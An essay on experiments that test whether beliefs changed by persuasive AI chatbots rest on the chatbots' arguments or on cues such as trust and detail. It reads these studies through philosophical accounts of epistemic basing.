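# Experimental tests of whether persuaded beliefs are based on the arguments given

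## What it means to base a belief on an argument

Research on AI persuasion measures how much a conversation with a chatbot changes what people believe. The topics include politics, conspiracy theories and plain questions of fact, and in most of the studies the researchers instruct a large language model to argue for one side. They now know a fair amount about how much beliefs change, but much less about what the new beliefs are based on. A person may base the new belief on the argument, meaning the facts and reasoning the AI gave to support its claim, or may simply take the AI's word for it. Or a cue may have produced the belief. A cue is a feature of the message or its source, other than the argument, such as a confident tone, a friendly persona or a compliment.

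Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it "basing", and they have disagreed for half a century about what it consists in. The disagreement matters for the experiments because each account of basing suggests its own way of testing for it, and the known objections to an account tend to involve cases that its test misses.

### Four routes to one belief

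Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 questions with two possible answers each. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother or rougher than the ball. Participants then discussed a few of their questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot instructed to persuade them of an assigned answer. Suppose that Ruth, a participant, is sure at first that the Earth would be rougher, because it has the Himalayas. The chatbot argues for "smoother", and after a few minutes she agrees.

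Ruth may have followed the calculation. The Earth is about 12,700 km across and Everest rises a little under 9 km, roughly 1/1,400 of that diameter. On a ball 57 mm across, Everest would therefore be about 0.04 mm high. If the bumps on a real billiard ball are higher than that, the Earth is smoother. Ruth can check the division herself, though she probably has to trust the chatbot for the measurements. Her belief is still based on the argument, because she accepts the conclusion for the reasons that support it and could have drawn it herself if the chatbot had left it out.

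Or Ruth may have skipped the arithmetic and taken the chatbot's word. She then believes the Earth would be smoother because the AI said so and she considers it reliable, which gives her belief a testimonial basis. She may instead have looked at the figures without following them and inferred that anything able to produce so much detail must know the subject. Or the chatbot may have told her that her instinct about mountains was clever, and she agreed with it because she liked it more for saying so.

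Taking someone's word is an ordinary way of learning things. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye counts believing a man guilty on the testimony of many witnesses as a paradigm case of believing for a reason, along with beliefs based on inference and eyesight. Trusting a claim because it is detailed is shakier but not foolish, since people who know a subject can usually supply figures and people who are bluffing often can't. Detail is a less dependable sign of knowledge when it comes from a language model. In several of the billiard-ball conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, the chatbot gave Everest a scaled height of around 0.15 mm, which is nearly four times too much, and someone judging only by the level of detail would not notice the error.

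So Ruth can reasonably trust the chatbot, or take detail as a sign of knowledge, without basing her belief on the argument. Her trust would have supported the belief without any calculation, and a different calculation with as much detail would have been just as good a sign of knowledge. The compliment is a worse basis for belief than either, since it gives her no reason to think anything about the surface of the Earth.

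### Having a reason and believing for it

All four Ruths have the same calculation on the screen, and the concept of basing is meant to capture how they differ. Ye illustrates it with two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and believe that they will get an A. Anna believes this because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Their evidence is equally good, but something is wrong with Barry's belief and not with Anna's. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) describes this as the difference between a justifiable belief and a justified one. Barry has reasons that would justify his belief, but he has not connected the belief to them.

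A memory test cannot establish whether Ruth's belief is based on the calculation. She may be able to recite the calculation a week later and still believe its conclusion only because an AI endorsed it.

A belief can also be based on a bad reason. Philosophers distinguish the considerations that count in favour of a belief (normative reasons) from those for which a person actually holds it (motivating reasons), and a motivating reason can be mistaken. If Ruth reasons carefully from the chatbot's wrong figure for Everest, her belief is based on an argument, but the argument is faulty. A finding that people respond to arguments would therefore be only partly good news, because they might respond to bad ones.

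### The causal account and its wrong turnings

Most philosophers who write about basing think that it is a kind of causing. Blake-Turner illustrates the main argument for this view in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*. Someone has several good reasons to take an umbrella: it is raining, it suits her outfit, and it would do as a walking stick. She takes it for only one of these reasons, and it is hard to say what distinguishes that reason from the others unless it caused her to take the umbrella. Donald Davidson argued for the causal view of actions in 1963, and it now dominates thinking about belief too. In Paul Moser's 1989 version, a person bases a belief on a reason when the reason, together with her awareness that it supports the belief, causally sustains the belief. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this sustaining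 to the way a rope holds up a hanging plant.

If basing a belief on an argument means that the argument causes the belief, the natural test is to remove the arguments from the AI's messages and measure how much of the effect on belief remains. This is called an argument ablation. Jones and colleagues included a condition of this kind, in which participants saw a single line naming the supposedly correct answer. That line changed their beliefs less than a conversation did.

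However, a reason can cause a belief through a deviant causal chain, meaning that it causes the belief without being the reason for which the person holds it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, becomes rattled, drops his cup of tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia has helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing that his leg hurts.

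An argument can cause a belief without being what the belief is based on. Suppose a chatbot supports a claim with a calculation. Ruth is impressed by the decimals, concludes that the chatbot knows its subject, and believes the claim. The calculation caused her belief, and she would not hold it if an experimenter had deleted the calculation, but she bases it on the chatbot's apparent expertise. An ablation, which removes the argument and measures the change in belief, therefore captures all of the argument's effect, including any effect it has only because it looks impressive.

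Philosophers have proposed several ways to rule out the bad causal paths. Kevin McCain (2012) counts only direct causes. This rules out the tea case, since the pain comes between Sylvia and the belief about the leg, and it would also rule out the case of the impressive decimals. But it excludes the earlier steps of long arguments too. If Ruth infers the scaled height of Everest from the ratio, and the conclusion from the scaled height, then on McCain's view her conclusion is based only on the last step. McCain accepts this and says that the conclusion still depends on the earlier steps. John Turri (2011) instead requires that the way a reason causes a belief display one of the person's cognitive habits, such as taking experience at face value or reasoning in a certain pattern. Ye objects with the example of Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class, and always believes he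 is running when he is. Joe therefore has a settled habit of passing from the first belief to the second, but nobody would say that he bases his belief that he is running on his belief that he is late.

Ye's own proposal adds the condition that the reason causes the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. This seems the most useful version for judging experiments. If Ruth merely admires the decimals, she has no view about whether a ratio of one in 1,400 supports "smoother", so her belief isn't based on the calculation. Under this condition, an experimenter would have to show that the argument made a difference and also find some sign that people saw how it supported the conclusion, for instance that a worse argument of the same length and polish persuaded them less.

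### Lehrer's lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer challenged the causal account with a case in which a belief seems to be based on a reason that does not cause it. A lawyer defends a man accused of eight murders. All the evidence indicates that the client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes that he also committed the eighth. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in the cards, consults them. They indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, and he believes it. He then re-examines the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the same thing, and recognises that it does. But the crimes are so horrible, and he wants so strongly to see one culprit for all of them, that the reasoning could never have convinced him by itself. Only the cards sustain his belief. Lehrer concludes that the reasoning nonetheless gives the lawyer knowledge, and so his belief is based on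 it.

Many readers disagree with the verdict. Alvin Goldman found it intuitively wrong to credit the lawyer with knowledge if the cards alone determine what he believes. Robert Audi pointed out that if the cards had gone the other way, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty, even with exactly the same proof available. Korcz replies that this complaint is really about the unreliability of the cards, since if they were perfectly reliable and the lawyer knew it, his sincere recognition of the proof would again seem to be part of the basis for his belief.

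A chatbot is a better stand-in for the reliable cards than anything available to Lehrer. A different Ruth might work through the arithmetic and agree that it is sound, but have such a vivid mental picture of the Himalayas that the arithmetic alone would never have changed her mind. She changes it because the claim came from an AI. If asked about the calculation, she will explain it correctly and call it convincing. Audi's point provides a test of her case, which is whether she would have believed the opposite if the chatbot had argued for it. Experimenters can't run this test on Ruth, but they can run it on groups, as Jones and colleagues did, by having the chatbot argue for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others.

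Marshall Swain tried to keep both the causal idea and Lehrer's verdict. On his counterfactual account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it, or would have caused it in the appropriate circumstances. To apply the second clause, we imagine the person without the actual causes of the belief, but with the belief, the reason and as much of the rest of his outlook as possible. We then ask whether the reason would cause the belief. In Lehrer's example, we imagine that the lawyer has no cards but still believes his client is innocent. His wish for a single culprit cannot then be in force, because it would have blocked the belief. That wish was the only thing stopping the reasoning from causing the belief, so the reasoning would have caused it, and on Swain's account the belief rests on the reasoning.

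In Joseph Tolliver's objection, a physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, not the reverse. But if she held both beliefs without having made the measurement, her belief about the period would cause her belief about the length, since she knows how to calculate either from the other. On Swain's account, each belief is therefore a basis of the other. A defender can reply that the student would have to draw a new inference, which is more change than the account permits, but this reply depends heavily on where that limit is set.

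An experiment that keeps the argument and removes the AI's authority comes fairly close to Swain's procedure. But Swain stipulates that the belief stays, whereas an experimenter can only remove the authority and see whether the belief forms. Korcz warns against confusing the two. In Korcz's example, if the actual cause of a belief had been absent, the person might have gone somewhere else, been hit by a bus, and never formed the belief. Similarly, if Ruth had not thought she was talking to an AI, she might have stopped reading before the calculation.

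### More support than a belief needs

A belief may also have two supports, each sufficient on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, where either the four or the fifth alone would hold it up. If the calculation is enough to persuade Ruth, and so is her trust in the chatbot, her belief rests on both and is overdetermined. She would still be persuaded if an experimenter removed the argument, but the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that her original belief was not based on the argument.

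The outward result is the same when one support is only a reserve. In Jonathan Kvanvig's example, a timer switches on a lamp at seven, but he would have switched it on by hand if the timer had failed. Ruth's trust may likewise play no part in her belief until someone deletes the calculation. An ablation gives the same result whether her trust supported the belief all along or only began to when the calculation was removed. She may also have several reserves, relying on the AI's reputation without the argument, and on its confident tone without the reputation. Researchers who removed these one at a time could find little change at each step and wrongly infer that none of them mattered.

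### What she thinks, what she would give up, what she would say

On doxastic accounts, basing depends on whether the believer takes the reason to be a good one, not on what causes the belief. Tolliver holds a view of this kind, with an added condition to get the direction right in the pendulum case. Ye cites Adam Leite as an exception to the causal consensus, because Leite holds that the right belief about one's reasons is enough for basing. One difficulty is that young children seem to believe things for reasons without having any concept of evidence. A more serious difficulty for present purposes is the case of Ezekiel, a cult member who believes whatever his leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but it would be absurd to say that all his other beliefs are now based on his belief in God. Ruth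 could be in a similar position if she agrees that the numbers prove the chatbot's point only because the chatbot says they do.

Helen Longino and Audi therefore require both that the reason cause the belief and that the person have the belief about the reason. Korcz accepts either condition as enough, but adds that the person's opinion of the reason must come from the reason and the belief it concerns. This excludes Ezekiel, whose opinion comes from his leader. Critics object that the two halves of this definition are so different that it seems contrived to fit the cases.

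On the basic dispositional account, as Bondy (2017) describes it in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Ram Neta defends a related but more elaborate account, in which the person has a disposition to let the reason guide her and displays that disposition in believing. An experimenter could test for basing of this kind by showing Ruth that the calculation fails and seeing whether she gives up the conclusion. However, she might give it up partly because the error made her trust the chatbot less.

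Blake-Turner argues that a disposition can help explain an event without being displayed in it. Suppose a fragile vase is dropped, and a demon who hates it when fragile things hit hard surfaces shatters it with a ray at the moment of impact. The vase's fragility is part of the explanation, since it provoked the demon, but the shattering does not display the fragility, as it would have if the floor had broken the vase. Ruth might similarly drop her belief on hearing that the calculation was wrong because the whole subject now embarrasses her. Explaining why that doesn't count as displaying the relevant disposition seems to require the notion of the right sort of causing, which was the original problem. Overdetermination is also a problem, because someone with two sufficient reasons for a belief can lose one and keep the belief. People also replace their reasons. In an example from the Stanford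 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader thinks Pablo Neruda was a great poet because great poets are revolutionaries and Neruda was one. He comes to see that this does not follow, but by then he also believes that winners of the Nobel Prize in literature are great poets, and Neruda won it. He keeps his opinion throughout, although its basis has changed completely. So a belief that survives the refutation of an argument may have been based on that argument until it was refuted.

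The remaining account on Bondy's list appeals to the reasons people would give for a belief if asked. It resembles Leite's view, and it suggests that the easiest test is to ask them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories, persuaded participants mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. If a belief is based on whatever reasons a person would sincerely offer for it, these answers come close to showing what the participants' beliefs were based on. But people can sincerely offer a reason that did not produce the belief, which psychologists call confabulation. Korcz imagines bar patrons who have been led by subliminal messages to believe that the bar sells hot pretzels. None of them would mention the messages, and most could presumably give some other reason.

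Under these accounts, durability, the share of a persuasion effect still present at a later measurement, is not a sign that a belief is based on an argument. The two are easy to confuse because a lasting belief seems more serious. Ruth could follow the calculation perfectly on Monday and return to her earlier view about the mountains by Friday. She could also keep her new belief for years because of a compliment, and people keep many sound beliefs long after forgetting the evidence for them.

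### One person and an average

In a standard persuasion experiment, a participant rates how strongly she agrees with a statement, talks with a language model instructed to change her mind, and then rates the statement again. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the conversation, or to a control group that gets no persuasion on the topic, so that the groups differ systematically only in what happened to them. The persuasion effect is the average change in belief that the conversation causes, measured against the control group if there is one and otherwise against the first rating. Jones and colleagues put typical effects at about 5 to 15 percentage points.

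Their own measure runs from −100 (complete confidence in the answer the adviser opposes) to +100 (complete confidence in the answer it defends). They halve each person's change to make it comparable with other studies. If the adviser defends "smoother" and Ruth goes from 70% confident in "rougher" to 40% confident in "smoother", her score rises from −70 to +40, and her change enters the average as 55 points.

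Whether Ruth bases her belief on the argument is a fact about her, but the experiment gives a result only about the group. She cannot both read the calculation and not read it, so nobody observes what she would have believed without it. Suppose that a full conversation produces an average change of 10 points and a bare statement of the answer produces 4. These averages are compatible with all, some or none of the new beliefs resting on the argument, so we cannot conclude that the argument accounts for six tenths of the effect and trust for the rest. For example, suppose that anyone who is persuaded moves by 50 points and everyone else stays where they were. In a group of 100, the full conversation has then persuaded 20 people, and the bare statement would have persuaded 8, whom we can take to be among the 20. Those 8 would have accepted the chatbot's word alone, but with the calculation in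 front of them they may have followed it and believed on that basis too. The other 12 needed the calculation to be there, but perhaps only as a sign that the chatbot knew its subject. All 20 new beliefs rest on the argument if everyone followed the calculation, but none does if the 8 took the chatbot's word and the 12 treated the calculation only as a sign of expertise.

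## Experiments that take the arguments away

The example of the 100 people used invented numbers and assumed that anyone who accepts a bare statement would also accept the full conversation. Two recent experiments provide real numbers. One of them supports a conclusion about individuals even without that assumption. The conclusion is about whether people needed the conversation, which is different from whether they believed because of its arguments.

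### The arithmetic of an ablation

An argument ablation compares a full treatment, in which the AI defends a claim with facts and reasoning, with a stripped treatment, in which it defends the same claim without them. In the earlier example, the average change was 10 points with the full treatment and 4 with the stripped one, so removing the arguments reduces the effect by 6 points and leaves 40% of it.

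Even without persuasion, people who qualify for a study by rating a belief highly tend to rate it a little lower the second time. If this drift accounts for 1 point in each group, removing the arguments still reduces the effect by 6 points, but the share of the effect that remains is 3 out of 9, or a third. Researchers can use an untreated control group to estimate how much drift to subtract. The share is also less certain than either group's average, because it comes from dividing one estimate by another.

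The hardest decision is what the AI should say in the treatment without arguments. If it only states its claim in one line, participants lose the conversation as well as the arguments. If it keeps talking, whatever else it says may persuade or annoy them. One of the two experiments used the one-line claim, and the other kept the AI talking.

### Conspiracy theories without the evidence

For *Just the Facts*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited Americans online and asked them to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain why. GPT-4 condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The 1,290 people in the main analysis all started at 50 or above, with an average of 82. They then had three rounds of chat with GPT-4 and rated the same sentence again.

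In the Baseline arm, the researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant that the theory was unsupported, working from the reasons the participant had given. In the No Facts arm, they also instructed it to persuade, but forbade counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking and every other strategy based on reasons. The model still had to make clear that it believed the theory was false, so participants were supposed to learn its opinion without the reasons for it.

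The other six arms kept the evidence and changed something else. In the facts-only arm, the researchers told the model to describe the evidence accurately, address the participant's claims in detail and explain what the evidence implied about the theory as a whole. They did not tell it to persuade. In the Concise arm, they told it to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. In the Overt and Adversarial arms, the model had its Baseline instructions, but they told Overt participants that the AI would try to change their minds and Adversarial participants that they were about to debate it.

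Two arms tested how belief was measured. In Abstracted Summary, GPT-4 left the participant's specific evidence out of the sentence participants rated, in case people had stopped believing a detail but still believed the theory. In Belief-First Rating, participants rated their belief before elaborating on the evidence for it, in case elaborating first had distorted the initial rating.

| Arm | Change from the Baseline | Participants | AI's words per conversation | Mean fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
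|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 333 | 1,226 | 10.88 (8.65 to 13.11) |
| No Facts | Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 829 | 3.81 (1.36 to 6.27) |
| Facts only | Inform, with no instruction to persuade | 127 | 1,340 | 11.62 (7.92 to 15.32) |
| Concise | Keep replies as short as possible | 137 | 588 | 13.83 (9.57 to 18.09) |
| Overt | Participants know the AI's aim | 132 | 1,254 | 9.10 (5.74 to 12.45) |
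| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate | 131 | 1,262 | 11.85 (8.02 to 15.69) |
| Abstracted Summary | Rated sentence omits the participant's evidence | 164 | 1,229 | 13.31 (9.72 to 16.90) |
| Belief-First Rating | First rating comes before elaboration | 137 | 1,258 | 10.28 (6.80 to 13.75) |

Only the No Facts condition differed detectably from the Baseline. The researchers estimate that it kept 35% of the Baseline effect, with a 95% interval from 1% to 72%. Forbidding evidence clearly weakened the effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to show how much of the effect remains without evidence.

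The comparisons that found no difference are also imprecise. Each could reliably detect only a loss of at least 6 or 7 points or so, which is more than half the Baseline effect, so each could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points from a cue. The data for the Overt arm are compatible with a loss of slightly more than half the Baseline effect.

The abstract of an earlier version of *Just the Facts*, which gives the sample as 1,297, calls the No Facts result "a null effect" without naming the comparison. The comparison can't have been with the Baseline, because the same abstract singles out No Facts as the one condition that undermined the effect. It can't have been with an untreated group either, because all eight arms were treatments. Presumably the researchers meant that belief did not fall detectably from participants' own first ratings. In the later version it did, since the interval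 around the 3.81-point fall excludes zero.

A fall from the first rating may still be drift. The newer version adds a second experiment, in which 203 people discussed something unrelated with an AI, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief in their conspiracy theory fell by 1.40 points. Subtracting this from the earlier figures leaves about 2.4 points for No Facts and 9.5 for the Baseline, so the effect without facts is about a quarter of the Baseline effect. Even if we treat the 1.40 as exact, the interval for No Facts then runs from roughly zero to 5 points. The subtraction is rough because the two experiments were run separately and the second used a newer model, GPT-5.2. But it suggests that the old description and the new one are similar. An AI that called a conspiracy theory false without giving evidence reduced belief only a little, and possibly not at all.

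The second experiment also kept the arguments but removed the conversation by having some participants read a single message tailored to their reasons, with no chance to reply. Their belief fell by 11.76 points, compared with 14.59 after a full dialogue. Relative to the control group, the single message produced an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Back-and-forth may add to the effect, but most of it seems to occur without a conversation.

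### What else the No Facts prompt removed

Length can't explain why the No Facts arm reduced belief so little, because its conversations were longer than those in the Concise arm, where belief fell by more than three times as much. The model made about 26 fact-checkable claims in a Baseline conversation, 18 in a Concise one with about half as many words, and only 7 in a No Facts one. Most of the No Facts claims were vague or beside the point. Fewer than one per conversation was a specific empirical claim, such as the temperature that the steel in the Twin Towers reached, compared with an average of about 13 in the other arms.

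Specific claims can also make the AI seem competent. Someone who thinks the Moon landing was staged may learn from the AI that a rod along the top edge held out the Apollo flag. That fact gives them a reason to stop treating the flag as proof of a hoax, but it also suggests that the AI knows a lot about the Moon landing. A participant might give up the theory because of that impression, as Ruth did when the decimals impressed her. The No Facts prompt removed both the reason and the impression. The researchers acknowledge that it removed several features at once, including facts, citations and precision, so the weak result does not show which of them mattered.

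The AI also became less responsive. Participants had just written out their reasons for believing the theory, and the Baseline prompt told the model to work from them. The No Facts prompt did not, and the model could hardly have done so anyway, because answering a reason usually requires giving another. It suggested that one participant travel "a bit away from the tangled web of details" of the Kennedy assassination, and told another that it was not asking them to change their mind based on facts or evidence. About a quarter of the No Facts participants who later explained their reaction complained that the AI was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other arms. If the evasions put people off, No Facts persuaded them less than a plain assertion would have, and the comparison with the Baseline exaggerates what the arguments contributed.

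Any arguments the model gave despite the prompt would have the opposite effect, making the comparison understate what arguments can do. One participant believed that an ancient group still controls society. The model remarked how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and asked the participant to imagine keeping enormous ones around the world for centuries. This is a fairly good argument, and the participant's rating fell from 75 to 50. The model told a believer in the Illuminati, whose rating fell from 85 to 65, that running the world would be like organising a potluck dinner for thousands of guests. It even hinted at an alternative explanation to a UFO believer by remarking that stories grow as people retell them. That rating fell from 85 to 10. The researchers selected these excerpts from 129 conversations, and nobody can tell from a single case what moved the rating, but the excerpts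 do show that the model did not reliably follow the ban on reasons. If such lapses were common, some of the 3.81 points came from arguments.

Experiments in politics, where people may have more at stake than in a theory about the Moon, offer some support. *Just the Facts* reports in its discussion that when Lin and colleagues (2025) stopped AI canvassers from using factual claims in experiments on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the canvassers became much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the most effective strategy on British political issues was to instruct an AI to use large quantities of facts and evidence. These results make it less likely that facts matter only for conspiracy theories. But facts look impressive in politics too, so removing or adding them also changes how competent the AI seems.

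### A bare answer instead of a conversation

In the third of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 undergraduates either to discuss five of their questions with a chatbot or to see a one-line hint about each, which removed both the conversation and the arguments. The chatbot, GPT-4.5, had up to five minutes per question to argue for an answer in short messages. The hint appeared under the words "The LLM Assistant says:" and stated which answer was correct without giving a reason.

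For the fifth question, which was the main test, the researchers chose the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI always defended the wrong answer, and 42% of participants switched to it after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. The researchers calculate that about 3% would have switched by chance, assuming that a person who is certain never does so and a person with no confidence does so half the time.

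The hint therefore produced 40% as many switches as the conversation, or 36% if we first subtract the chance rate from both. Confidence changed by an average of 20 points after a hint and 39 after a conversation, so by this measure about half the effect remained. Presumably the hint made many people less sure of their answer without getting them to switch.

The researchers also varied whether the AI had been right about the first four questions, and whether participants found out. The conversation beat the hint by 15 to 42 percentage points in all four combinations.

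The AI's assertions without arguments seem to have been more persuasive in this experiment than in the one on conspiracy theories. This may be because people expect a machine to know the answer to a physics problem, and have little reason to mind if their own answer was wrong. Someone who distrusts official accounts of an assassination may see no reason to accept an AI's account either.

Even so, the hint is an imperfect measure of how much the chatbot's answer alone would have persuaded people. The instructions described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", whereas participants in the conversation condition expected "an advisor". A chatbot that repeats its answer and responds to doubts also has more chances to win trust than a one-line hint does. No group talked to a chatbot that insisted on its answer without giving reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect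 of the arguments from the effect of the chatbot's insistence.

In the first four questions, the AI sometimes defended the right answer against a participant who had chosen the wrong one, and sometimes the reverse. Among participants who did not find out the correct answers, the chatbot won people over 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Hints, which gave people only the AI's word, succeeded about equally often when true (25%) and when false (32%), much as Lehrer's lawyer would have followed his cards either way. If the true answers had simply sounded more plausible, the true hints should have done better too. The chatbot's greater success when it was right is therefore some evidence that people were responding to its arguments and not only to how well-informed it seemed.

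However, each adviser was either right about all four of these questions or wrong about all four, so a true argument usually came from an adviser that had been right before. On the first question, before the adviser had a record, the chatbot succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 59% with false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled the conversations, from all four experiments, in which the truth of the answer was independent of the adviser's record. In these, the chatbots succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The gap came mainly from people who had been confident at the start. The researchers estimate it at 17 points for someone who was 90% confident and about 1 point for someone who was 50% confident.

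Part of this advantage may come from the chatbot's performance rather than the listener's judgement. Across the experiments, chatbots defending a false answer gave it up in 8% of conversations, while those defending a true one almost never did. Without the conversations in which the chatbot gave in, the pooled advantage narrowly misses statistical significance. The chatbots also used more mathematics when defending the truth, and a participant could have found it impressive without following it.

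### How many people needed the conversation

The switching rates of 42% and 17% allow a calculation about individuals. Suppose that each participant has a definite response to the conversation and a definite response to the hint, although only one of these ever happens. Participants then divide into four groups, whose shares of the population we can call *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

- *a* would switch after either treatment;
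- *b* would switch after the conversation but not after the hint;
- *c* would switch after the hint but not after the conversation;
- *d* would not switch after either.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, these shares should be about the same in both conditions. The people who switch after a conversation are those in *a* and *b*, so *a* + *b* = 0.42. The people who switch after a hint are those in *a* and *c*, so *a* + *c* = 0.17. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *b* − *c* = 0.25. Since *c* can't be negative, *b* must be at least 0.25. As a share of everyone whom the conversation won over, the people who would have resisted the hint therefore make up

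*b* / (*a* + *b*) ≥ (0.42 − 0.17) / 0.42 ≈ 0.60.

So at least about 60% of the people who switched after a conversation would not have switched after a hint. This share is called the probability of necessity. If we assume, as in the example of the 100 people, that everyone who accepts a bare statement would also accept the full conversation, then *c* is zero and the share equals that minimum. But the assumption may be false, because someone might defer to a one-line answer yet notice the mistake once the chatbot tries to explain it. If everyone who would accept the hint is like this, then *a* is zero, *b* is 0.42, and everyone who switched after a conversation needed it. The data are therefore compatible with any share from about 60% to 100%.

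The calculation requires that the people in the two conditions were comparable and that one participant's treatment did not affect another's answer. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at first, but excluding people afterwards can make them less so. Jones and colleagues excluded 17 people who admitted consulting outside sources, and a conversation may lead more or fewer people to do this than a hint does. Sampling error matters more, because with 203 people in the conversation condition and 217 in the hint condition, an approximate 95% interval for the lower bound runs from 43% to 71%.

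The calculation also compares whole sessions, since participants had already had either four conversations or four hints before the fifth question. So the 60% applies to people who would have resisted if they had received hints throughout. It may not apply to someone who had four conversations and then a hint.

We can do a similar calculation with the results of *Just the Facts* by counting the people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, from thinking the theory more likely true than false to thinking the opposite. Of those who began above 50, 52 out of 315 in the Baseline arm ended below it, compared with 7 out of 123 in the No Facts arm. So at least about two thirds of the people who crossed in the Baseline arm would not have crossed if the AI had followed the No Facts prompt. This figure is much less secure, because it depends on only seven people in the No Facts arm.

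As in the example of the 100 people, those who needed the conversation may have followed its argument, merely been impressed by it, or needed only the chance to raise an objection and get any reply at all. Those who did not need the conversation may have followed the argument anyway. The calculation therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of people who based their new belief on the argument. The chatbot's final answer in this experiment was also always wrong, so anyone who based their belief on its argument was relying on a bad argument.

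### When the arguments and the cues are each enough

An ablation can also understate how much arguments matter. Suppose that arguments alone would persuade 30% of people, cues alone would also persuade 30%, and the two together would persuade 35%. Removing the arguments from the full conversation would lower the rate by only 5 percentage points, and so would removing the cues instead. Researchers might conclude that neither contributes much.

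Many of the people persuaded in this example are overdetermined cases, meaning that either the arguments or the cues alone would have persuaded them. If adding cues never undoes the effect of the arguments, and adding arguments never undoes the effect of the cues, then the 35% persuaded by both together include everyone whom either would persuade alone. The arguments alone would persuade 30% of people, and so would the cues alone, so at least 25% must belong to both groups. At least 25 of every 35 persuaded people are therefore overdetermined cases. The formula for the probability of necessity gives a minimum of (0.35 − 0.30)/0.35, or about 14%, for the share of persuaded people who needed the arguments, although the arguments alone would have persuaded 30 of every 35.

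A fourth condition, with neither arguments nor cues, would show whether the arguments and cues are what persuades people. If hardly anyone changes their mind, then either the arguments or the cues alone can produce nearly all of the persuasion. If about 30% still do, neither adds much, and something else in the experiment is changing people's minds. In practice the condition is hard to construct, because even a one-line hint has a source that people may trust.

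This problem is more serious for the six comparisons in *Just the Facts* that found no difference than for the No Facts result. The researchers removed features one at a time and acknowledge that they did not test them in combination. For example, telling participants that the AI wanted to persuade them may have made it seem less neutral, but its apparent knowledge could have compensated. In the No Facts arm, the AI was still fluent and friendly and still stated its opinion, but these features could not make up for the missing evidence.

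In every arm of that first experiment, including the one with the debate, the evidence came from a fluent AI that had been described to participants beforehand as "neutral and non-judgmental". So the people persuaded by the evidence may also have needed a source they were willing to believe.

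## Experiments that make the arguments worse

An ablation removes the appearance of an argument along with its content, so it cannot show which of the two persuaded people. A more precise test makes the argument worse but keeps the message's length, tone and format the same. Any difference in how much the two versions persuade must then come from something people noticed in the content.

### Three ways to spoil an argument

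An argument can have a false premise. For example, the chatbot might say that the bumps on a real billiard ball are twice their actual height, which few people know. Ruth could then follow every step of the argument and still be misled.

An argument can also have true premises but a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that if the Earth were shrunk to a ball 57 mm across, Everest would be 0.04 mm high, over a thousand times less than the ball's width, and that the Earth would therefore be smoother. Both figures are right, but the conclusion requires Everest to be lower than the bumps on a real ball, and comparing it with the ball's width doesn't show that. Logicians call such an argument invalid, because its premises could all be true while its conclusion was false.

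Finally, the premises can give the conclusion only weak support. Photographs from orbit show a smooth-looking planet, which is slight evidence for "smoother". Most arguments about news, politics or conspiracies are deductively invalid, because evidence usually makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The strength of their support depends on how much more likely the premises, if true, would make the conclusion.

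An experimenter who forces an AI to be truthful may also weaken its case, since the AI can no longer invent the evidence it needs. For example, it might have to replace a forged confession, which would be strong evidence if it were real, with a true but minor coincidence.

### Empty reasons and weak ones

In an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, a stranger asked to jump the queue at a photocopier, sometimes adding "because I have to make copies". This reason was uninformative, since everyone in the queue had to make copies, but people agreed more often than when the stranger gave no reason. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that merely giving an explanation can influence people. However, the empty reason helped only when the favour was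 small, and the experiment measured compliance rather than belief.

In their best-known experiments, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam. The strong arguments persuaded more, but this is unsurprising because the researchers had sorted the arguments largely by whether they provoked favourable thoughts in other students, so "strong" partly meant "persuasive". The more informative result is that the strength of the arguments mattered less to students who did not expect to sit the exam themselves.

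Researchers who study software interfaces have used the photocopier design too. In *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested a nutrition app that gave users a real explanation of its recommendations, an empty one or none. The empty explanation produced about as much trust as the real one, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

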